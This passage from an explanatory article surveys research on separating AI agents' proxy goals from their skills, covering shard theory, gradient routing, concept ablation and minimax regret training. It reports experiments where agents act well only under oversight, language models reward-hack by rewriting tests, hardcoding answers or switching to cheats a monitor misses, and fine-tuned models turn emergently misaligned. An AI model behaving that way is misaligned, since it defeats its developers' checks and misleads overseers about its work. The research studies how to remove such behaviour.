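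Turner gives a similar account of an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. Reward strengthens routines such as grabbing any rubbish in the middle of the agent's view. If the agent's concern for rubbish consists only of those routines, removing the concern would also remove the grabbing.

Udell expects training to produce many partial goals. His hypothetical reward system strengthens everything that was active in the last 30 seconds but not immediately before that. This includes many useless twitches, which never build up because they don't reliably lead to reward. A proxy that brings in even a little extra reward does build up, provided the network can represent it.

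How entangled an agent becomes depends on whether its shards share feature detectors, and so draw on a single model of the world, or each keep their own. Udell leaves this open. In a maze agent with a shared model, removing the pull towards the corner could leave path-finding untouched. With separate models, removing the corner shard would also remove that shard's path-finding, which is harmless if the cheese shard has an equally good copy. But if the corner shard handles long journeys and the cheese shard only the last few squares, removing the corner shard would leave the agent unable to reach distant cheese.

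Udell concedes that shard theory will probably not succeed. He says it doesn't adequately explain how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after making them and without any new reward or punishment. The theory is also hard to test inside a network because there is no agreed way to tell which weights or activations make up a shard.

### Which account fits the maze agent?

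The best evidence for shards in the maze agent is that straight-line distance to the cheese appears to affect its choices. This distance would matter if seeing cheese nearby triggered a learned response to pursue it, which is how Mini and colleagues describe the effect. Turner had proposed looking for such an effect before the project began.

Turner also points out that "go to the top-right region" could not have earned full reward in training by itself, since the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. The agent seems to have learned a pull toward the corner and another toward the cheese, which together earned the reward. So the usual description of goal misgeneralization, in which several goals fit the training data equally well and the agent learns the wrong one, doesn't quite describe it.

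The edits to the cheese-tracking channels fit a modular account better. With one activation changed, the agent could often find its way to a place with no cheese. If the network had, for instance, used the cheese to locate the top right, contradictory signals about the cheese might have ruined its navigation.

These findings are compatible if several context-dependent pulls feed into the same path-finding machinery, as in Udell's shared case. The channels near the output that push the agent up or right are closer to the fused picture, because they help the agent reach both the cheese and the corner. Whether a network has shards or modules may therefore vary by layer.

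### The cost of a goal slot

Shard theory describes how goals and skills could grow together, and another argument addresses why training wouldn't separate them afterwards. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay mainly about whether AI systems will secretly scheme against people, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that "goal slots are expensive". A goal slot is a part of the network that holds a goal, and replacing its contents would make the rest of the network immediately serve the new goal. They observe that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

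They take their explanation from Beren Millidge, another AI researcher. An agent with only one goal can save memory and time by discarding information that is useless for that goal, exploiting regularities that hold only for its present task, and storing ready-made answers to problems that keep coming up. An agent that can switch to any goal has to keep the information in case another goal needs it, and can't use the other two shortcuts.

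On a 10×10 grid of squares, a table of the best move from every square to one destination has 100 entries, while a table that covers every possible destination has 10,000. An agent could also handle any destination by storing a map, which is smaller because it only needs to record whether there is a wall between each of the 180 pairs of neighbouring squares. But the agent would then have to search the map for a route whenever its destination changed. If training only rewards reaching one square, neither the other 9,900 entries nor the map increases the agent's reward.

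The argument is weaker for an agent that constantly faces new mazes. The cheese-seeking agent could not have relied on a fixed table of moves, because the walls were different in every level. It needed a general way to turn a picture of walls into a route, and a network that has one may need little more to accept a different destination. The agent had much less need to be flexible about destinations, since the cheese was always in the same small region. We should probably expect a trained agent to be flexible about whatever varied in its training and specialized in everything else.

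Millidge sees full separation of goals from skills as one end of a tradeoff between generality and efficiency. He thinks we should neither expect it by default nor aim for it as an ideal. But someone who wants to remove a proxy goal may well see it as an ideal, since the flexibility that is wasteful in training would make the goal easy to remove.

### What a single value estimate leaves out

Successor features, a way of splitting value estimates into parts, show exactly what an agent can afford to lose. Let φ be a list of features for each step, such as whether the agent has just reached the cheese and whether it has just reached the corner. Let w list how much reward each feature brings, so that the reward is φ·w. For a fixed policy, the successor features of a state are the expected totals of the features from then on:

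ψ = E[γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + γ³φ₃ + …]

φ₁ describes the next step, φ₂ the one after, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Because w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum, and the value of the state is

V = E[γ(φ₁·w) + γ²(φ₂·w) + …] = ψ·w

All the information about what the agent will encounter is in ψ, and all the information about what is worth encountering is in w. An agent that stored ψ and w separately could evaluate its current policy against a new goal just by changing w.

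Suppose an agent is walking along a corridor with the cheese 3 steps ahead and the corner 5 steps ahead, and the episode continues after it reaches the cheese. If γ is 0.9, then ψ = (0.9³, 0.9⁵) = (0.729, 0.590). If the cheese and the corner are each worth 0.5, the value is about 0.66. A second corridor has the corner 3 steps ahead and the cheese 5. The next table gives the value of walking along each corridor under three sets of rewards.

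| Reward for cheese, corner | Cheese at 3, corner at 5 | Corner at 3, cheese at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 1, 0 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| 0, 1 | 0.590 | 0.729 |

A critic trained on the rewards in the top row has to output 0.66 in both corridors. If the network stores only that number, nobody can recover the other two rows from it, because the same 0.66 would have to become 0.729 in one corridor and 0.590 in the other.

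This shows that training doesn't require separation, but separation could still occur. To output the right value in corridors of many different lengths, the network has to take both distances into account. Its earlier layers may well represent the distances separately before later layers combine them, in which case editing the earlier layers could change one without the other.

Even that reason for separation disappears if the cheese is always in the corner. Both features then occur on the same step, so ψ has the form (x, x) and the value is (w₁ + w₂)x. Agents that value only cheese, only the corner, or both equally would therefore make the same predictions if their two rewards had the same sum, and the network needs only one distance.

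Storing ψ would not give the agent a full goal slot either, because ψ describes what happens under one policy. If the cheese became harmful, with w = (−1, 1), the agent could calculate that walking along the corridor was now worth about −0.14 and that standing still was better. But to find a detour around the cheese, it would need successor features for a policy that takes the detour, or some other way of planning one.

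### Habits that come from skill

In CoinRun, the designers linked the coin to the wall by always putting the coin in the same place. A skilled agent can also create such links through its own behavior. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, imagines an office robot that fetches coffee and makes photocopies. The quickest way to the coffee machine avoids the printer room, so the robot normally enters that room only when someone wants copies. When the usual corridor is blocked one day, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and returns with a photocopy.

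Suau and his colleagues call this policy confounding. An agent's policy affects which situations it meets, and this can create a correlation that is false elsewhere in the same environment. To define it, let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's representation keeps. The representation is confounded if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for what happens next. The left side is the reward in the states that the agent visits under its policy π. The "do" on the right means setting the kept variables by hand and considering every state that matches them, including states the agent never visits.

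In Suau's main example, an agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. It always starts near the key. Once it has learned the task, it always has the key by the time it reaches the far part of the corridor, so it can ignore whether it has the key and keep moving toward the door. If the researchers start it beside the door without the key, it tries to open the door anyway.

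Goals and skills can fuse this way during training even if they were separate at the start. Early in training, the agent wanders around the corridor both with and without the key, so it needs to track whether it has it. As the agent improves, it is no longer in the corridor without the key. The rule "if holding the key, go to the door" can then shrink to "at this spot, go right". Someone who later wanted to edit the agent so that it went back for a missing key might find no signal for the key left to use.

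Suau finds that a common ingredient of training reduces the problem. Many algorithms replace Q(s, a) in the formula for changing the weights with the advantage, which is Q(s, a) minus the average value of the situation. When the average covers all the states that look the same to the agent's representation, the advantage equals

(1 − P) · (Q − Q̃)

P is how often this state and action occur among those look-alikes, and Q̃ is the average Q of the rest. Rare cases therefore have more influence on each update than common ones.

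Suppose the agent always goes right when it is near the door, and has the key on 95% of its visits there. If we ignore the penalty for each step, going right has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Near the door | Share of visits | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Without the key | 5% | 0 | −0.95 |

If training uses Q, visits without the key have no effect, while visits with the key keep strengthening "go right". If it uses the advantage, each visit without the key pushes strongly against going right, which favors representing the key. The two methods make the same changes on average over unlimited data, so the difference comes from training on small batches, many of which contain only the more common visits with the key.

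In three simple environments, agents trained with Q failed when they had to leave their usual paths, while agents trained with the advantage coped. But using the advantage can only strengthen the influence of rare cases that occur in training. If the agent never arrives without the key, the average value is 1 and the advantage is zero, so the agent gets no training signal to check for the key. Similarly, the maze agent did not encounter cheese far from the corner during training. Langosco and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization, which normally uses the advantage, and it still learned a tendency to go to the corner.

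### Proxies that make learning possible

Some agents might never have become skilled without a proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, suppose an untrained agent moving at random has a 1 in 20 chance of picking up a key in each episode, and then a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a chest. It will earn its first reward after about 400 episodes. If the designers also reward it for picking up keys, it will earn its first reward after about 20. Once it can fetch keys reliably, it should reach a chest by chance about once every 20 episodes and learn the second half of the task. With a longer chain of steps, an agent without intermediate rewards might never finish the task.

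The drawback is that training has now rewarded keys for their own sake, and the agent has learned to navigate mazes by seeking them. If its navigation remains tied to keys, removing its interest in keys would damage its navigation too. But an agent that goes on to seek chests can reuse what it learned, much as Brown and Young's agents seemed to reuse their navigation skills when their goal changed.

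Udell thinks reward alone is too sparse to train a capable agent in a complex environment. He expects the most intelligent systems to also need self-supervised training, in which they learn by predicting their own observations. If he is right, this training would probably help keep skills separate from goals. An agent can learn to predict where a corridor leads without being rewarded for reaching the end, and that skill is useful whatever the agent's goal is.

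### Is there a goal to separate?

Belrose and Pope doubt that an agent has an underlying goal that could be separate from its skills. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that such a goal exists and explains the agent's behaviour. They propose goal reductionism instead, in which an agent learns many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to summarize the results as a goal.

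Belrose and Pope illustrate the point with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. In the frog's natural surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection, because selection could not favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no such precise inner aim, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

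The same question arises for an agent trained with the coin always at the wall. But here the difference between aiming for the coin and aiming for the wall showed in the agent's behaviour once the researchers moved the coin. Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. In practice, though, designers can't always foresee which situations the agent will meet.

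Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is modest, the chosen plan depends heavily on what the language model tends to propose. If N is enormous, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. "Avoid lawsuits" is not a good description of what the system does in either case.

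The problem Rohin Shah raised about retargeting a search would also apply to giving this planner a new goal. Even with a different classifier, the language model would propose the same plans.

However, goal reductionism leaves open whether goals are entangled with skills. Like the two possible CoinRun networks, agents that behave identically can respond differently to an edit. A reductionist can say two such agents have the same goal and still care which is easier to repair.

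### Search as a shorter solution

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an agent's internal search, defended the idea of goal slots in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. He repeated his argument that training favours compact, general procedures, and compared general-purpose search to the solutions networks learn when they generalize instead of memorizing, since both are compressed.

A general search has a shorter description than a set of specialized routines only if it replaces enough of them. Suppose each routine takes 100 units to describe, the general search takes 1,000, and specifying the search target takes 5.

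| Number of tasks | Separate routines | Search plus goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 11 | 1,100 | 1,055 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how Millidge and Wentworth could both be right. With one task, the search wastes space. With 20, it takes little more than half as much space as the alternative, and its goals are in a separate list that an editor could change. Wentworth could still be right about a network trained on a single goal if pursuing that goal involved many different subgoals.

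Wentworth also disputed the inference that a network trained end to end will lack separable parts. Evolution shaped whole organisms rather than assembling them from pretested modules, yet organisms are very modular. One of the essay's co-authors replied that modularity was too vague to be useful here, and asked for a stricter definition of search. The co-author also suspected that training either discourages search or favours only harmless kinds.

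Wentworth agreed that nobody understands search, or which solutions neural network training tends to find, well enough to formalize the compression argument. He also doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search is a compressed solution for current types of network. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect goal slots in some future systems than in agents like those researchers have edited so far.

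### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, treats separability as a matter of degree. A cleanly goal-directed system keeps its goal separate from the knowledge and reasoning it uses to pursue goals. In a messy one, what looks like pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires that are hard to sort into goals, beliefs and skills. Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear on the distinction. Even the cleanest system consists of small computations that don't look goal-directed by themselves, so someone who examines it too closely could mistake it for a messy one.

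He puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can often do a decent job of a task they have never tried, after only hearing it described. But they also take a biscuit because they happened to walk past the jar, and they do much of their work by instinct.

Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, and the need for speed and efficiency in a narrow range of situations to favour heuristics. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules might fail badly in a cryptocurrency market. Since no real agent has unlimited time or has trained on everything, he thinks even very advanced systems will probably stay messy to some extent.

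Changing a messy agent's goal may take more than a small adjustment. Carlsmith suggests that training might have to alter the agent's heuristics, its tastes and what it pays attention to before it could pursue a different goal well. An agent could also be worse at a task because it cares about something else. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but enjoys doing the farm's work efficiently. Bob will probably be the worse worker despite his best efforts, because he handles the animals more gently and finds the work distressing.

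Carlsmith notes that many people perform well in jobs they value only as a means to something else, such as spies working for governments they despise. So a person's values and abilities can be mixed without making every unwelcome task hard.

The effect of removing Bob's compassion also depends on the job used to test him. He would probably become better at working on the factory farm, but in a job nursing injured animals, he might lose much of his patience and his ability to notice signs of pain. Someone who measured his competence only on the farm would conclude that removing his compassion takes away none of his skills.

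## Can training confine a proxy goal to a removable part?

Ordinary training can store an agent's goal and its skills in the same weights. Designers could instead choose which weights learn from which episodes. If everything the agent learned from pursuing the wrong goal went into one part of the network, they could delete that part after training.

### Routing what the agent learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method for this. A gradient is the set of weight changes that would most improve the network's score on an example, and routing determines which of those changes take effect. To remove an unwanted behaviour, designers take three steps:

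1. They add extra neurons to the network.
2. They train the network, but when a label marks an episode as unwanted behaviour, they update only the extra neurons.
3. They delete the extra neurons.

Let F be the removable weights, R the rest, G_F and G_R their gradients, and η the size of each training step. The updates are

unlabelled episode: R → R + ηG_R and F → F + ηG_F

labelled episode: R → R and F → F + ηG_F

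The whole network still chooses the actions in both cases.

Labels usually miss some episodes that show the unwanted behaviour, and these episodes update both the removable part and the other weights. Cloud and colleagues argue that the removable part can still learn most of the behaviour, an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled episodes builds features for the behaviour in the removable part. These features are also active in unlabelled episodes, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

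In the toy network where an agent's preference for stepping towards the cheese was g × k, a head start can grow. Suppose labelled episodes have raised g and k to 1 in the removable part, while both are 0.1 elsewhere. Each grows in proportion to the other, so an unlabelled episode then raises the product 100 times as fast in the removable part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where unlabelled text on an unwanted subject changed the removable weights much more than other unlabelled text did.

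### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues tested routing on an agent in a 5×5 grid with a diamond on one random square and a ghost on another. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or after 32 steps. The designers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they could tell which object it had reached only if that object was under oversight. Each object had the same fixed chance of being under oversight, and the agent could see whether it was, so it could learn to behave well only when under oversight.

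The network had two modules, called experts, and a gate Γ between 0 and 1 that mixed their outputs:

Γ · (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) · (ghost expert)

The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either object. When the designers could identify the object, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to favour it. In other episodes, they updated the whole network. After training, they set Γ to 1, which removed the ghost expert's influence.

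With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by two other methods with 30% oversight. The first method penalized its agent for reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarded it for every other arrival. That agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight but still went to any other ghost that was closer than the diamond. The second method discarded every episode with an unknown outcome, and its agent never learned the best policy with less than 40% oversight.

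The researchers also trained an agent on a random sample of episodes whose outcomes were all known, which wouldn't be possible in the real setting. At 10% oversight, this agent needed three to four times as much training to match the routed agent, but eventually scored about 0.2 higher, on a scale where a diamond was worth 1 and a ghost −1. The routed agent almost never headed for a ghost alone, but it walked onto one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Deleting the ghost expert removed the attraction to ghosts without teaching the agent to go around them.

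The agent's path-finding clearly survived, but each expert received the whole grid and could learn its own path-finding, much like shards with separate models of the world. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a skill shared by both goals would survive.

### Removing reward hacking

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the method in reinforcement learning on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to remove reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Their labels came from a monitor, a simple program that recognized some hacks but not others.

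The researchers froze a pretrained model and added two small sets of neurons, called the "retain" and "forget" adapters, to every layer. Attempts that a monitor flagged as hacking updated only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient. All other attempts updated both adapters. The doubling kept the total pressure towards flagged behaviour about the same as in ordinary training. Without it, flagging would have acted as a mild penalty, and the model might have learned to hack in ways the monitor missed.

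The training algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward for similar attempts from its reward. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each, and two unflagged attempts earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts have advantages of 0.25 and −0.75. The retain adapter therefore mostly learns what not to do. Ward and colleagues left flagged attempts out of the average, which changes these advantages to 0.5 and −0.5.

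They also ran some "anchor" episodes with only the retain adapter switched on, so that it would learn to work alone. In their main experiment, these episodes used a different programming task with no opportunity to hack.

The main task was to combine integers into an expression that equalled a target number. The model, Qwen3-8B, returned a solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule against reusing numbers, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced test and none of the other cheats.

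With no intervention, the model replaced the test in most attempts, and two of three training runs collapsed. Penalizing flagged attempts stopped the model from replacing the test, but it then removed the rule against reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor could have mistaken the model for an honest one.

With routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in only 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. When the researchers instead updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the solve rate was similar but the model cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing itself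 accounted for most of the reduction in cheating.

The researchers also tested whether deleting the forget adapter reduced the model's skill on other programming tasks. On two of these, average performance rose from 67.0% to 68.9% and from 27.2% to 31.3%, though these changes were small compared with the variation between training runs. On four versions with less familiar prompts, performance fell by 3 to 7 points, even though the forget adapter had barely affected cheating there. Training had probably put some useful skill into the forget adapter, since unflagged attempts updated it too.

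### When the labels miss something

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters on six simpler tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and received a small bonus for using words like "actually". The monitor did not flag "indeed", so penalizing flagged answers taught the model to use that word instead. Across the six tasks, routing left the least hacking of any method, but the model often performed the task worse than it did with a penalty.

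Random gaps in the labels did limited damage. Routing led to less hacking than a penalty even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it could recognize. Systematic gaps could be more serious. In an addition task, routing worked when the monitor flagged "indeed" and missed three similar words. When the monitor instead flagged those three words and missed "indeed", the trained model hacked about 60% of the time. Most of the model's early hacks had used "indeed", so the monitor missed most of the hacks that training was reinforcing.

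Routing can fail even with a good monitor if the unwanted behaviour crowds out the wanted one. In a sorting task, the model learned to copy the original list whether or not this earned a reward. It stopped producing sorted lists, so training had no correct answers to reinforce.

It isn't clear how routing prevents hacks that the monitor can't detect. In the arithmetic task, the model was already earning full reward by replacing the test, so it had little reason to discover other cheats. This can't explain the results on the simpler tasks, where the model used undetected hacks throughout training. Absorption might explain them, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it. In exploratory tests, the sizes of the updates didn't separate the two adapters as clearly as in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

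The retained part also needed training on its own. Without anchor episodes, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the six simpler tasks and below the starting model's level in another. Leaving them out made no significant difference in the arithmetic task.

### Was the deleted part a goal?

The forget adapter's effects on other tasks suggest that it contained more than a habit of writing tests that always pass. On a set of programming problems from LeetCode, the model with both adapters cheated in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its solution, which was impossible in the arithmetic task. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the adapter hardly increased cheating. It seems to have learned to make a visible test pass by any available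 means, but only in tasks that resembled its training.

A second experiment, with the larger model Qwen3-32B, also suggests that routing can affect more than a single trick. This model learned by imitating recorded attempts at programming tasks, and the labels covered only 20% of the hacks. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30% of them. The two models solved a similar number honestly. Without the prompt, the benefit of routing was unclear. Each method had only one training run, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring an instruction to hack may itself be undesirable.

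Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities from dispositions. A capability is processing that a behaviour requires, such as detecting an object and computing a path to it. A disposition is processing that determines which behaviour the agent chooses. They expect dispositions to be easier to confine, because wanted and unwanted behaviours often require the same capabilities. But after a disposition has been deleted, the remaining network may have to control the agent in situations where it never did so during training. Further training could improve the agent's behaviour there but might also bring the disposition back.

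Qwen3-8B could already program before the routing began, so its forget adapter mainly had to learn a disposition. A maze agent that starts from random weights, however, learns to navigate in the same episodes that teach it a proxy goal, so routing those episodes into a removable part could also put much of its navigation ability there.

### Learning without a concept

Projecting a direction out of a finished network can damage skills that rely on that direction. If the direction is missing throughout training, the network may learn to do without it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to language models. The researchers choose directions that represent an unwanted concept and project them out of the activations during fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task.

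In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a side effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment. A model that learns to write code with hidden security flaws may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The next table shows their results for a model with 32 billion parameters. Flawed code counts as success here because the fine-tuning was meant to teach it.

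| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Flawed code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, directions of greatest variation | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection (GRASP) | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The model already wrote flawed code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning. Relative to that baseline, the two versions of concept ablation kept 83% and 88% of the increase that ordinary fine-tuning produced. The version that removed more of the misalignment also lost more task performance.

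GRASP is Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method. They fine-tune the model normally, find the main direction of change in each weight matrix, then fine-tune the original model again, removing that direction from every gradient. The model can still use what it had already learned along that direction, but training can't easily add to it. They argue that concept ablation is needlessly destructive because the task may need the deleted information, but their results don't always support this. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, a variant of concept ablation halved the rate of harmful answers, and the model's score on the narrow task rose from 2.28 to 2.85 out of 5.

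Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a more extreme result in a 14-billion-parameter model. Projecting out a small set of directions during fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give. Nadaf cautions that this isn't independent evidence of lost competence, because both results come from the same alignment ratings. A neutral task, such as giving good advice on the same subject, would be a better test of skill.

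The projection was much less effective when applied only after fine-tuning, removing just 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried projecting the same directions out of the gradients, but this had no effect. His directions came from the original model's activations, whereas GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, which may explain why only GRASP worked.

A network can also learn to encode a concept without using the direction that was projected out. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose the direction for gradient projection from labelled examples, harmful answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two. They think the model had learned to encode the same thing in other directions. Fel, Kowal and colleagues found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) that a concept projected out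 of a vision model during training can persist in a nonlinear form.

The other concept ablation experiments used pretrained language models, which have many ways to solve a new task. In a CoinRun agent, removing information about the end wall wouldn't prevent the agent from learning to move right, because it can do so without detecting the wall.

### Choosing levels that expose the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to prevent the proxy goal from forming. Their method relies on regret, which for a given level is

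regret = best achievable average reward − the agent's average reward

Minimax regret training is meant to produce the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over any set of levels. A second algorithm, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A policy that earns the full reward of 1 on 99% of levels, but nothing on the 1% where its proxy goal conflicts with the intended one, has an average regret of 0.01. If the adversary picks only the conflicting levels, the average regret rises to 1.

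The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels, however rare levels where the two goals conflict were in the original training set. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, including those where the goals conflict.

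Real training only approximates this. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere before the agent learned to seek the cheese rather than the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest version made small changes to high-regret levels and calculated the best achievable reward exactly. It worked in all three grid worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the two goals. When none did, it could work only if its changes could create such levels.

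This approach partly avoids the entanglement problem. If an agent learns the intended goal from the start, fusing that goal with its skills does less harm.

### What designers must know in advance

The methods differ in what they require designers to know about the proxy.

| Method | Knowledge of the proxy | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Labels for some episodes of unwanted behaviour | A remaining network that can work alone |
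| Concept ablation | Directions that represent the unwanted concept | A task the model can learn without them |
| GRASP | None in advance | An unwanted influence that dominates the weight changes |
| Minimax regret | None | Levels that separate the goals, with a correct reward in them |

Gradient routing is most useful when designers can recognize some unwanted behaviour but can't write a reward that excludes all of it. It still needs episodes in which the unwanted behaviour looks different from the intended behaviour. If the coin is always beside the wall, an episode in which the agent seeks the coin looks the same as one in which it runs right, so designers can't tell which to label.

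With minimax regret training, designers don't have to guess the proxy, but they must know the correct reward in unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those levels. If so, the adversary would train the agent to pursue the wrong reward.

### When the agent needs the proxy

In Keys and Chests, an agent has to collect keys before it can open chests. If designers labelled all key collecting as unwanted, every successful episode would update only the removable part. Deleting that part could remove most of what the agent knew about opening chests, as well as its interest in keys. To avoid this, designers would have to label only the collection of surplus keys, which rarely happens when keys are scarce. Projecting out information about keys during training would be no better, because the agent would rarely find a key and so rarely earn a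 reward.

Minimax regret training suits this case better in principle. The best policy collects the keys it needs and ignores the rest, so only useless detours count as regret. In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward, and one of the researchers' methods used the highest reward the agent had earned in a level. If the best possible reward is 0.9 but the agent has never earned more than its usual 0.3, the true regret is 0.6 and the estimate is zero. The adversary would then skip a level the agent needs to practise.

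In Keys and Chests, the level-changing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used estimates of the best achievable reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think errors in these estimates explain the result. Chests are scarce in the levels that separate the goals, so the agent is unlikely to earn a high reward there by chance. When the same adversary used exact values instead, the agents it was used to train stopped collecting too many keys.
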